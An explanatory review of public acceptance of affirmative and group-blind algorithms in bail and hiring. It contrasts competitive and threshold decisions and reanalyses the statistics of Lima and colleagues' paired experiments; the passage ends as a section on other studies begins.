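# Public acceptance of group-conscious algorithms in bail and in hiring

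## What makes hiring a competition and bail not?

Courts and employers in the United States use algorithms to score people. In a criminal court, the score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or offend again before trial, and a judge considers it when deciding whether the person should wait for trial at home or in jail. In a company, the score estimates how well an applicant fits a job, and recruiters use it to decide whom to interview. Designers of these tools often leave out race, but some scholars want algorithms to take a person's group into account and favour members of groups that have suffered discrimination.

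Americans seem to mind group-conscious algorithms less in hiring than in bail. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on each setting. They chose the two settings partly because job applicants compete with one another and defendants do not. But whether people compete depends on how many of them can get the good outcome, and we can't tell that number just from knowing that a decision is about hiring or bail.

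### Bail and the risk score

A criminal case can take months, and the law presumes the defendant innocent until the verdict. A judge has to decide where the defendant spends that time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a large mid-Atlantic city where a bail judge can release a defendant on recognizance (in effect, on a promise to come back), attach conditions such as reporting to a pretrial officer, set monetary bail, or order detention. For monetary bail, the defendant or a bondsman typically deposits 10% of the sum. The term "bail decision" covers all of these options, including those that involve no money.

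At this stage, the law in that city lets the judge consider only the risk that the defendant will skip a hearing or be arrested again before the case ends, not guilt or punishment. Detention is also meant to be unusual. The US Supreme Court has called it a "carefully limited exception" to the norm of liberty, a phrase that appears in *About the Public Safety Assessment*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). APPR helps courts adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free risk tool used statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties elsewhere.

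APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the PSA uses nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missed hearings, another for new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violent arrests. Each is based on points, which depend on how strongly each fact was associated with that outcome in past cases. A score therefore describes how people with a similar history have behaved. A public fact sheet from Fresno County, California, pairs a missed-hearing score of 1 with a success rate of 89%, which means that about one in nine people with the lowest possible score still fails to turn up.

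The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Each locality writes its own table linking scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision. The mid-Atlantic city uses its own algorithm, which does make a recommendation. It recommends release without conditions for the lowest scores, about a quarter of cases, and always recommends detention for a new-arrest score of 6. The algorithm ignores the defendant's race and gender, but the judge's copy of the report shows both. Judges often overrule the recommendation, and Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they overrule it.

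That study models each judge as estimating the defendant's risk, comparing it with a personal limit, and releasing everyone who falls below that limit. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe the same practice among designers of risk tools, who first choose an acceptable level of risk and then release the people under it. Under this kind of threshold rule, a defendant with a predicted risk of 28% gets the same decision no matter how many other defendants there are that day.

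### Scoring applicants

The hiring algorithm in the experiment by Lima and colleagues reads résumés and cover letters, gives better candidates higher scores, and recommends whom to interview. Companies already use software to screen applicants. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the software company Workday must face claims in court that its AI screened out job applicants at other companies.

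In both hiring and bail, a program predicts by turning a person's record into a score, but the scores are used differently. An employer with a fixed number of interviews ranks the applicants and takes them from the top until the places are filled. Under this ranking rule, a score of 78 may be enough one month and not the next, depending entirely on who else applied.

### Algorithms that see group membership

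A group-blind algorithm does not take group membership as an input. Corbett-Davies and Goel formally define this as "anti-classification". They divide what the algorithm knows about a person, x, into protected features, such as race and gender, and unprotected features. A decision rule d is blind if d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ have the same unprotected features. An algorithm can be blind to one protected feature but not another. COMPAS, a risk tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, does not use race but does use sex.

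A group-conscious algorithm's output depends on group membership, but its purpose need not be to favour anyone. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-blind score overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools to make its risk scores more accurate.

Lima and colleagues told some participants about an affirmative algorithm, which, among people with similar qualifications (or, in bail, similar charges and records), was more likely to recommend members of groups that had historically faced discrimination. Other participants read about a discriminatory algorithm, which favoured historically privileged groups. A third set read about an equal-treatment algorithm, which was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. The experimenters call this last algorithm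 "fair", but that label is better avoided when fairness is in dispute.

Treating similar people alike usually means ignoring which group they belong to, but not always, because people can be similar in their records or in their risk. If a man and a woman have identical records, a gender-blind tool gives them the same score even though her risk is lower. Wisconsin's tools score them differently because they base equal treatment on risk. People who say they want everyone treated the same could mean that either similar records or similar risks should get the same score.

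One way to build an affirmative bail algorithm is to lower the risk scores of people from overpoliced groups. Another is to keep their scores the same but raise the score above which they are detained. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 and black defendants only if they score above 6. In hiring, the equivalent is a bonus added to the applicant's score.

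### Ten interviews

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and the employer has time for 10 interviews. Eight applicants score above 81, and the next four score 79, 78, 76 and 75. The applicants with 76 and 75 belong to a group that the employer wants to help, and nobody else near the cut-off does. The employer adds five points to the group's scores. Those two applicants now have 81 and 80, which puts them in ninth and tenth place. The applicants with 79 and 78 drop to eleventh and twelfth.

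Two people gained an interview and two people lost one. A bigger bonus might change which applicants are affected, or lift three and push out three, but every gain would still require a matching loss. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) states this generally. Let f(x) be the probability that a person with features x receives the resource. The rule f has capacity c if the average of f(x) over the whole population equals c, which here is 10 out of 100, or 0.1. Because the average is fixed, raising f for some people means lowering it for others. A decision is competitive in this sense when places are limited, so that choosing one person means not choosing another.

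Each displaced applicant loses an interview, which amounts to a one-in-ten chance of being hired if all ten interviewees had equal chances at a single post. The employer may also lose, since the ten interviewees' original scores are now lower by 6 points in total (79 + 78 − 76 − 75), or 0.6 points each on average.

Whether that is a real loss depends on the original scores. If the algorithm had been underrating the group by five points, the bonus corrects a mistake, and the employer gains 4 points. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a mathematical study of hiring under fairness rules, separates these two possibilities by calculating the employer's short-term and long-term results separately, using the candidates' true values for the long term. It also calculates how many extra places would make up for the employer's loss under a rule of equal selection rates. Extra places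 would also help the displaced applicants.

### A limit of 30%

Suppose a court releases every defendant whose predicted risk of reoffending is below 30%. It then raises the limit to 35% for one group and releases 8 more defendants. Their predicted risks average 32.5%, so we would expect 8 × 0.325 = 2.6 additional reoffences.

No other defendant's outcome changes. Someone from another group with a risk of 32% stays in jail, as he would have under the old rule. He can complain that the court holds him to a stricter standard, but not that one of the eight took his place. In a non-competitive decision like this one, each person can get the favourable outcome without anyone else losing it.

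The harm falls on people outside the courtroom, the victims of those 2.6 offences. Nobody can name them in advance, whereas the employer could read the displaced applicants' names off the ranking. The benefit is that eight people are out of jail, of whom 5.4 on average would not have reoffended.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues offer a way to judge whether 2.6 crimes is a lot. They value a detention rule as the crimes it prevents minus a constant c for each person detained, where c is the harm of one detention measured in crimes. The best rule then detains a person exactly when the predicted risk is at least c. A court with a 30% limit is therefore behaving as if keeping one person in jail were as bad as 0.3 crimes. By that court's own standard, freeing eight people is worth 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 crimes, so the affirmative rule's net loss is 0.2 crimes. Small departures from the limit produce small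 net losses because people just above it were close calls. That would be little comfort to a victim, and the formula is crude, since it treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful.

The arithmetic is also right only if the risk scores are accurate, which is less certain for some groups than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk of minorities. If the scores of the eight were 5 points too high, their true average risk would be 27.5%, which is under the limit for everybody else, and the expected number of reoffences would be 2.2. An outside observer may therefore be unable to tell an affirmative rule from a correction for bad data.

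### Two equal people

Suppose two defendants are alike in every respect the court cares about, and each has a predicted risk of 28%. The court releases both. If each has a risk of 32%, it detains both. In either case, the court doesn't have to choose between them.

When two equal applicants compete for the last interview, by contrast, the employer has to turn one of them away. It could break the tie with a lottery. Bachmat and Livni Navon include a lottery in their definition of a threshold rule. People above the threshold get the resource, people below it do not, and people exactly on it get it with a probability chosen to fill the remaining capacity. The employer could also break the tie by group membership. If it uses group membership only to break ties, it never passes over an applicant for someone with a lower score.

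Lima and colleagues told their participants that, given similar people, the affirmative algorithm is more likely to recommend the one from the marginalised group. This wording describes a milder policy in hiring than in bail. In hiring, a reader can take it to mean that the algorithm breaks ties that had to be broken somehow. In bail, scarcity doesn't force a choice between two equally risky defendants. To favour one, the algorithm has to hold them to different limits, sending one home while the other stays in jail.

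The tie-breaker has more effect when scores are coarser. If an employer with ten interviews to offer grades applicants from 1 to 6, and thirty get the top grade, the tie-breaker decides who gets every interview.

### When bail is competitive and hiring is not

Bail becomes a competition in the same sense as hiring if jail beds are scarce and judges fill every one, so the difference between the two does not come from the nature of courts or companies. In the bail example, suppose the jail is full and 30% is simply the risk level at which the beds run out. Judges detain the riskiest defendants first, and the last bed goes to someone just above 30%. The court again frees eight defendants from one group, with an average risk of 32.5%. If judges fill the eight empty beds, they detain the riskiest of the people who would otherwise have gone home, with an average risk of, say, 29%. These eight now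 go to jail because the other eight did not. The expected number of additional reoffences falls from 2.6 to about 0.3, since the newly detained would have committed about 2.3 themselves. Most of the harm has moved from potential victims to other defendants.

Jail space isn't fixed the way ten interviews are, though. In *Assessing Risk-Based Policies for Pretrial Release and Split Sentencing* (2015), a model of the Los Angeles County jails, each pretrial release reduces the jail population in three ways: the defendant is out before the case ends, is less likely to go back to jail when it ends, and serves less time if he does go back. So releases can relieve the scarcity that made defendants rivals.

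Researchers often create the scarcity themselves by fixing the share of defendants who are jailed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning algorithm. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, and alternatively cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Holding the jailing rate fixed makes sense because jailing more people reduces crime even if the judge is bad at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed for the same reason. But when the rate is fixed, the algorithm can free a defendant the judge jailed only by jailing another the judge freed. Defendants therefore compete for release in the study, even if the real jail has empty beds.

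Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how much such a design affects the apparent drawbacks of an affirmative rule. They took 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and considered only rules that detained 30% of them. A single risk limit for everyone, the best rule for public safety, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. A rule requiring equal detention rates detained 30% of each group. Of those detained under this rule, 17% were low-risk, meaning the single limit would have released them. They made up about five in every hundred defendants overall. An equal number of high-risk defendants went free in their place, and the estimated amount of violent crime by released defendants rose by 9%.

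The researchers also tried equalising the false positive rate, which in bail is the share of people flagged as high risk among those who would not reoffend. Under the single limit, this rate was 32% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Equalising it did less harm, with 14% of detainees being low-risk and violent crime rising by 7%.

These harms come from swapping defendants. If a court instead raised the limit for black defendants and left it unchanged for white defendants, no low-risk person would go to jail and more people would go free overall. The same authors prove that the two ways of setting up the problem, with a fixed harm assigned to each detention or with a fixed number of detentions, lead to the same best rules. Each level of harm matches exactly one detention rate, so the finished rule doesn't show whether jail beds were limited. The difference shows only when someone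 changes the limit for one group and checks who else is affected.

A requirement of equal rates can make one defendant's outcome depend on other people's even when there are plenty of jail beds, because a court can meet it by jailing more of one group as well as by releasing more of the other. The affirmative rule in the worked example avoids this by setting a higher limit for one group and changing nothing for the rest. When the total is fixed, this dependence is unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) shows that separate thresholds for each group can satisfy a fairness rule at a fixed selection rate, but one group's threshold can then loosen only if another's tightens.

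The criminal courts also make some decisions that are competitive from the start. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. In its simulation, 5,000 white and 5,000 black residents have court dates, transport costs $5 a mile, the budget is $10,000, and black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. Spending the money to maximize appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving black residents half of the rides produces 710. Each person's ride uses money that could have paid for someone else's. The paper contrasts this with diabetes screening, where a health system can test everyone above a 1.5% risk and testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested.

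When resources are limited, the limit tends to override the preferred balance between fairness and other goals. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a method for choosing a threshold by weighing those goals, subject to a cap on how many people can receive an intervention. The cap, rather than the preferred trade-off, determined the threshold in 7,275 of 9,000 cases (80.8%).

A tight cap can also make a group-blind ranking favour one group without anyone intending it. Bachmat and Livni Navon simulate a predictor whose scores are more spread out for one group than for the other, as can happen when it has better information about that group. When there is room for only 1% of the population, the group with the wider spread takes a large majority of the places, because most people with extreme scores belong to it. This is one reason an employer with very few places might want an affirmative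 algorithm, but it is a weaker reason when there is room for half the applicants.

An employer can take the competition out of screening by using a fixed cutoff, as the court did. Suppose it interviews everyone who scores 78 or more, however many that is. The five-point bonus now brings in the applicants with 76 and 75, and no one else loses an interview, including the applicants with 79 and 78. The employer spends staff time on twelve interviews instead of the ten it had planned.

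Lima and colleagues call hiring competitive because candidates compete for one position. But the algorithm in their study recommends people for interviews, and an employer can always add another interview. If there is still only one job, adding interviews just moves the competition to the next stage. Going from ten interviewees to twelve, for example, lowers the average interviewee's chance of an offer from one in ten to one in twelve. Only an employer that hires everyone who qualifies removes the competition. A released defendant faces no second round of this kind, because once the judge has let him go, nobody else's release reduces his chance of staying out.

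## What did the experiments that paired hiring with bail find?

Lima and colleagues described a hiring algorithm to 598 people in the United States and a bail algorithm to another 595, and asked each person to rate it. They did not tell participants how many applicants could be hired or how many defendants could be released. In both settings, people preferred the equal-treatment algorithm. They rated the affirmative algorithm clearly higher than the discriminatory one in hiring, but rated the two about equally badly in bail.

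The researchers analysed the two experiments separately, so they didn't test whether the results for hiring and bail differed. Their tables contain enough numbers to run that test, and the answer depends on which algorithm is the baseline.

The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. Lima's website lists other work from 2025 and 2026 among its selected publications, but not this paper.

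### What participants read

In both experiments, participants read vignettes (short invented descriptions) and then answered questions. Lima and colleagues recruited 600 people for each experiment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They excluded seven people in total because they failed an attention check or couldn't say at the end which kind of decision they had read about.

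The hiring algorithm learned from several companies' past decisions and scored résumés and cover letters. The bail algorithm learned from past court decisions and scored defendants on their charges and criminal records. A high score favored an applicant but counted against a defendant, because the bail score represented the risk of reoffending within two years. The bail participants also read a short introduction explaining that a defendant who gets bail pays a deposit, or offers another financial guarantee, and promises to return to court.

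About a quarter of the participants, the control group, learned nothing more about the algorithm. The others read one more paragraph describing an affirmative, discriminatory or equal-treatment algorithm. None of the versions used the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory", or named a particular race or gender.

Both experiments used the same wording for the affirmative algorithm, which "was found to be prioritizing" the groups that had faced discrimination. This is an odd way to describe affirmative action, because it sounds as if an audit had uncovered a bias that nobody had asked for. Someone who would support a company's open effort to make up for past discrimination might still dislike a tool that turned out to favour some applicants for no stated reason. The shared wording doesn't obviously skew the comparison between the experiments, but it makes the ratings a weak guide to how people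 would judge an announced policy.

The researchers also varied what participants did before the vignette. Some read two paragraphs about the history of discrimination in hiring or bail, then rated how fair such decisions are in their country. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. Combining these three introductions with the four descriptions of the algorithm made twelve versions of each experiment. Each person saw only one version, and about 50 people saw each.

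Participants rated the algorithm on four measures:

- **Fairness**, from 0 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair).
- **Trust** that it makes good recommendations, from 0 to 6.
- **Objectivity**, from −3 to 3, averaged over four statements, such as that its recommendations are reasonable and logical.
- **Support** for its making recommendations, from −3 to 3.

All four scales have a range of six points, so we can compare gaps across them. The fairness question in hiring asked how fair the recommendations were *for job candidates*, and the bail version presumably asked about defendants. An applicant who loses an interview to someone else is a job candidate, so the hiring question covers the people whom an affirmative algorithm harms. The bail question leaves out the victims of crimes by released defendants, because they are not defendants. For that reason alone, one might expect the affirmative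 algorithm to get worse fairness ratings in hiring than in bail.

### The fairness ratings

The affirmative algorithm got worse ratings in bail than in hiring. In hiring, it scored 1.22 points below the equal-treatment algorithm, 0.55 below the control algorithm and 0.90 above the discriminatory one. All three differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. In bail, it scored 1.99 points below the equal-treatment algorithm and 0.85 below the control. It scored 0.25 above the discriminatory algorithm, but this difference was not significant.

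These gaps are large. Ratings from people who read the same description typically differed from their average by about 1.6 points. Favouring marginalized groups lowered ratings by about three-quarters of that amount in hiring and one and a quarter times that amount in bail.

On the other measures, participants in both settings rated the equal-treatment algorithm highest and the discriminatory one lowest. In hiring, though, people trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm nearly as much as the control algorithm, and the gaps of 0.23 and 0.34 points were not significant. Bail participants rated the affirmative algorithm significantly below the control on all four measures.

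### Testing hiring against bail

The gap between affirmative and discriminatory algorithms was significant in hiring but not in bail. That alone doesn't show that people distinguish the two kinds of algorithm in hiring but not in bail, because one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The statistician Andrew Gelman warned against this kind of inference in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), just after seeing a leading political scientist and a psychologist make it.

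The p-values can even fall far from the significance threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman imagines two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.2 and the other with 0.005. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) Most researchers would ignore the first and call the second strong evidence. The results are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. They are 1.5 standard errors apart, but because both estimates are noisy, their difference has a standard error √2 times larger. The difference is therefore only about 1.1 of its own standard errors.

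Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, set out the proper comparison for medical researchers. Take two estimates from separate groups of people, E₁ and E₂, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. Then:

d = E₁ − E₂

SE(d) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

z = d / SE(d)

By convention, the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The squared standard errors can be added because different people took part in the two experiments, so the errors in the two estimates are independent.

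For the gap between the affirmative and equal-treatment algorithms, the published standard errors are 0.1874 in hiring and 0.1855 in bail:

d = 1.990 − 1.216 = 0.774

SE(d) = √(0.1874² + 0.1855²) = 0.264

z = 0.774 / 0.264 = 2.9

So the penalty relative to equal treatment really does seem to be larger in bail. Now take the gap between the affirmative and control algorithms instead:

d = 0.845 − 0.545 = 0.300

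SE(d) = √(0.1897² + 0.1908²) = 0.269

z = 0.300 / 0.269 = 1.1

A difference that small could easily be chance. The table applies the same formula to the other gaps in fairness ratings.

| Gap in fairness ratings | Hiring | Bail | Difference | SE | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative below equal-treatment | 1.22 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Affirmative below control | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
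| Affirmative above discriminatory | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Equal-treatment above control | 0.67 | 1.14 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| Discriminatory below control | 1.44 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

The fourth row helps to explain the first two. Compared with the control, the affirmative algorithm scored 0.30 points lower in bail than in hiring, and the equal-treatment algorithm scored 0.47 points higher. Together these differences make up the 0.77. On these estimates, about three-fifths of the apparent domain effect comes from people viewing equal treatment more favorably in bail, and two-fifths from their viewing the affirmative algorithm less favorably. This split is rough because neither difference is significant by itself.

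The affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory algorithm was 0.65 points smaller in bail than in hiring, partly because the affirmative algorithm did worse in bail and partly because the discriminatory algorithm fell less far below the control there.

### Which comparison matters?

For a court or company choosing between an affirmative tool and an equal-treatment one, the relevant comparison is the difference in public acceptance between the two, which is larger in bail than in hiring. The comparison with the control comes closer to measuring how much people's opinion of an algorithm changes when they learn that it favours marginalized groups.

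However, the control is not neutral, because people who are told nothing about how an algorithm treats different groups may make their own assumptions. If they suspect more bias in bail algorithms than in hiring algorithms, acceptance in the bail control would start lower. The affirmative algorithm would then reduce acceptance less, and a promise of equal treatment would raise it more. That would fit the pattern in the table, although the experiments can't confirm this explanation.

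Lima and colleagues report that participants considered bail decisions in general less fair than hiring decisions. On the overall question, bail averaged −0.69 and hiring −0.53 on a scale from −3 to 3, but that difference could be due to chance (z is about 1.4). The clearest difference was in whether the process treats people with respect and dignity, where bail scored 0.27 points lower (z is about 2.6).

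The estimate of 0.30 is too imprecise to treat as zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.83, which is compatible with no difference or with one as large as 0.77. The two experiments would have needed about 7,500 participants in total, over six times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.30.

Results on the other three measures were similar. Each cell below shows how much worse the affirmative algorithm did in bail than in hiring, relative to the algorithm in the column heading, with z in brackets.

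| Measure | Relative to equal-treatment | Relative to control | Relative to discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.77 (2.9) | 0.30 (1.1) | 0.65 (2.4) |
| Trust | 0.80 (3.1) | 0.36 (1.4) | 0.69 (2.7) |
| Objectivity | 0.49 (1.9) | 0.33 (1.3) | 0.66 (2.6) |
| Support | 0.78 (2.9) | 0.56 (2.0) | 0.72 (2.6) |

All twelve estimates are in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people gave all four ratings and the same affirmative groups appear in every column. Support is the only measure on which even the control comparison reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it barely does.

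With twelve tests, some results could also be significant by chance. Within each experiment, Lima and colleagues made six comparisons per measure and used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Applying the same correction here raises the z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to about 2.64. The gap to the equal-treatment algorithm still exceeds that threshold on fairness, trust and support, but the gap to the control algorithm doesn't exceed it on any measure.

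There is therefore fairly good evidence that people prefer equal treatment over affirmative treatment more strongly in bail than in hiring, but much weaker evidence that they object more to the affirmative algorithm itself in bail.

### Liberals and conservatives

Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from conservative (−2) to liberal (2). In hiring, politics significantly affected how they rated the different algorithms on all four measures. The more liberal they were, the lower they rated the discriminatory algorithm and the more they trusted and supported the affirmative one. In bail, this effect was not significant on any measure, though it came close for trust (p = 0.06) and objectivity (p = 0.07).

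Politics may also matter more in hiring than in bail, but the researchers again didn't test the difference, and these data aren't enough to establish it. With each step towards the liberal end of the political scale, the affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one in support grew by 0.55 points in hiring and 0.23 in bail, a difference of 0.31 (standard error 0.19, z = 1.6). Its lead in fairness grew by 0.42 points per step in hiring and 0.28 in bail, a difference with a z of only 0.7. No such comparison between hiring and bail, for any pair of algorithms on any measure, gives a z above 1.7.

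Lima and colleagues also say that liberals rated the affirmative hiring algorithm as positively as the equal-treatment one, but their tables point to a different conclusion. The relevant test compared how fast each algorithm's ratings rose or fell with political leaning, and found no significant difference between the two slopes. Similar slopes mean that the gap between the algorithms' ratings stays about the same across the political scale, not that the gap is zero.

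The average hiring participant was about half a step to the liberal side of moderate, where the fairness gap between the two algorithms was about 1.22 points. The gap shrank by only 0.04 with each further step towards the liberal end, so we estimate it at about 1.16 points among the most liberal participants and 1.31 among the most conservative. For support, we estimate a gap of 0.73 points among the most liberal and 1.30 among the most conservative. Liberals seem to have been more willing to support the affirmative algorithm, but they still preferred equal treatment.

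The researchers' description of conservatives is better supported. By the same method, the affirmative hiring algorithm scored about 1.5 points higher on fairness than the discriminatory one among the most liberal participants, but no higher among the most conservative. So the political disagreement was mostly about whether favouring marginalized groups is any better than favouring privileged ones.

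### White and non-white participants

The pattern was reversed for race. Lima and colleagues compared the two-thirds of participants who identified as White with everyone else and found no significant difference in how the two groups rated the hiring algorithms. In bail, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than White participants did, by 0.79 points for fairness and about one point for each of the other measures. The two groups' ratings of the other bail algorithms didn't differ significantly.

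Here the comparison between domains gives a mixed answer. The table shows how much higher non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm.

| Measure | Hiring | Bail | Difference | SE | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Trust | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Objectivity | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Support | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

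The racial gap is significantly larger in bail than in hiring for trust and objectivity, but not for fairness or support, the measures closest to whether people accept the algorithm. Only about 50 non-white participants rated each algorithm in each experiment. With so few, even if the racial gap in fairness ratings truly differed by a full point between bail and hiring, the difference would probably be statistically significant, but it could be missed.

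The paper's summary overstates the findings on race, as it does on politics. It says racial minorities rated affirmative systems as positively as equal-treatment ones. In bail, the fairness gap between those two algorithms was 1.99 points overall. Based on the racial differences in the tables, the gap was about 0.9 points smaller among non-white participants than among White ones. If a third of the participants were non-white, the gap was roughly 1.4 points for them and 2.3 for White participants. The corresponding gaps in support were about 1.0 and 2.1 points.

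On average, participants rated the affirmative and discriminatory bail algorithms about equally fair, with the affirmative one ahead by 0.25 points, but the ratings differed by race. Non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.1 points fairer than the discriminatory one. White participants, who were the larger group, rated it about 0.2 points less fair, a difference too small to matter.

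The "non-white" category included Black participants (14% of the whole sample), Asian participants (9%) and people of mixed or other backgrounds. When the researchers plotted these groups separately, Asian participants' opinions of the affirmative algorithm were closer to Black participants' opinions than to White participants', but there were too few participants for a firm conclusion.

Gender made no significant difference to how people distinguished between the algorithms in either experiment.

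### Whom did they think the algorithm would help?

Since the vignettes named no groups, participants had to imagine who would benefit. Lima and colleagues asked them which groups came to mind as historically marginalized in their country, and the first author sorted the written answers into categories. About 82% of participants mentioned racial or ethnic groups. The next most common category was women and men, at 23%.

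People in both experiments answered the same question about the country as a whole, but their answers depended on whether they had been reading about jobs or courts.

| Group mentioned | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic groups | 79% | 84% |
| Women or men | 31% | 15% |
| People on low incomes | 10% | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 15% | 10% |

This time the researchers tested the four differences directly, and all are significant. The largest is in gender, which hiring participants were twice as likely as bail participants to think of. Participants in the two experiments therefore pictured partly different beneficiaries of the affirmative algorithm, so some of the gap between hiring and bail could reflect whom people were willing to help.

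In both experiments, each step towards the liberal end of the political scale raised the odds of mentioning a racial group by more than 50%. In the bail experiment, white participants had about 45% lower odds of mentioning one than non-white participants with similar politics, but in the hiring experiment there was no significant difference. The change in this gap between the two experiments just reaches statistical significance (z is about 2.0).

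Lima and colleagues conclude that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalized. That is plausible, but their analysis supports it only indirectly. They showed that liberals tended to name more groups as marginalized and, in hiring, to support the affirmative algorithm more. They did not report whether the people who named more groups also rated the algorithm higher. Liberals could do both for some other reason, such as a general belief that institutions should reduce inequality.

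### Telling people about past injustice

Introductions that had people think about the fairness of hiring or bail, or read about historical discrimination, had no significant effect on any of the four ratings in either experiment, whichever algorithm people read about. Lima and colleagues had expected both introductions to raise ratings of the affirmative algorithm, the second more than the first, because such an algorithm makes little sense to someone who thinks the existing system is fair.

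In the bail study, this wasn't because people ignored the text. Those who read about discrimination rated the fairness of bail decisions 0.56 points lower than those who only answered the question. They accepted, to some extent, that the courts were unjust, but did not become noticeably keener on an algorithm that favoured the victims of that injustice. In hiring, the text lowered the same rating by only 0.22 points, which was not significant, so the null result there may just mean that the text was unpersuasive. (The difference between 0.56 and 0.22 is not significant either.)

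The hiring study also had a flaw in that, unlike the bail study, it did not randomly assign people to read the historical text. The researchers first recruited people only for the two versions without the text. After finding that the fairness question alone had no effect, they wrote the text and recruited a separate group a week later.

The same four researchers did find an effect in another hiring experiment, with 716 participants, reported in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025). Information about injustice made participants from historically advantaged groups more negative and those from disadvantaged groups more positive. That experiment was about discrimination by algorithms, not about favouring marginalized groups, so it doesn't contradict the null result. But it suggests that the null result could mislead, because the main analysis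 of the paired experiments averaged over everyone who read the text. If White and non-white participants reacted in opposite ways, their reactions could have cancelled out.

The experiments could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them a 95% chance of detecting an interaction that explained about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

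### Two separate experiments

Each experiment randomly assigned people to read about different algorithms, so we can be fairly confident that the descriptions caused the differences in ratings. But Lima and colleagues recruited the hiring and bail samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The people in the bail study were on average 3.3 years older and 0.21 points more conservative on the five-point scale.

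The political imbalance is too small to explain much. The fairness gap between the affirmative and equal-treatment algorithms changed by about 0.04 points per step on the political scale in hiring and about 0.07 in bail, so a difference of 0.21 steps would account for less than 0.02 of the 0.77 points. It might account for more of the affirmative algorithm's lead over the discriminatory one, about 0.09 of the 0.65 points. The paper gives no comparable figures for age, so we can't do the same calculation there. Both samples leaned liberal and came from a paid survey site, so they may not represent Americans in general.

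A bigger problem is that hiring and bail differ in many ways, and with only one example of each, any of those differences could have produced the result. Lima and colleagues suggest that competition may make people more willing to give some groups priority, but they neither varied the amount of competition nor asked participants whether they saw any. An experiment could have varied it by telling some participants that the employer would interview everyone above a certain score, or that the jail had only a few empty beds.

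The vignettes also don't draw the contrast between hiring and bail very clearly. In both, the algorithm starts with a "list" of job candidates or defendants, then uses the scores to screen them. A reader could easily picture the court working down a ranking, as an employer would. The bail vignette even calls the defendant "the applicant" when it explains the score, apparently a leftover from the hiring version. The hiring vignette doesn't specify how many interviews are available, so readers could assume that everyone good enough would get one.

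## Do other studies find that the domain changes the judgment?

Other studies mostly find that the domain doesn't change the judgment. People asked to weigh a decision-maker's mistakes against each other gave much the same answers for bail, bank loans, insurance and healthcare. But none of these studies included hiring, and they asked a different question from Lima and colleagues, who told people outright that an algorithm favoured certain groups.

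### Weighing one mistake against another

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 American adults in 2022. They randomly assigned each person to one of two settings, pretrial release or bank loans. Each person then saw ten pairs of decision-makers and picked the one they preferred from each pair. A pair could be two humans, two algorithms or one of each.

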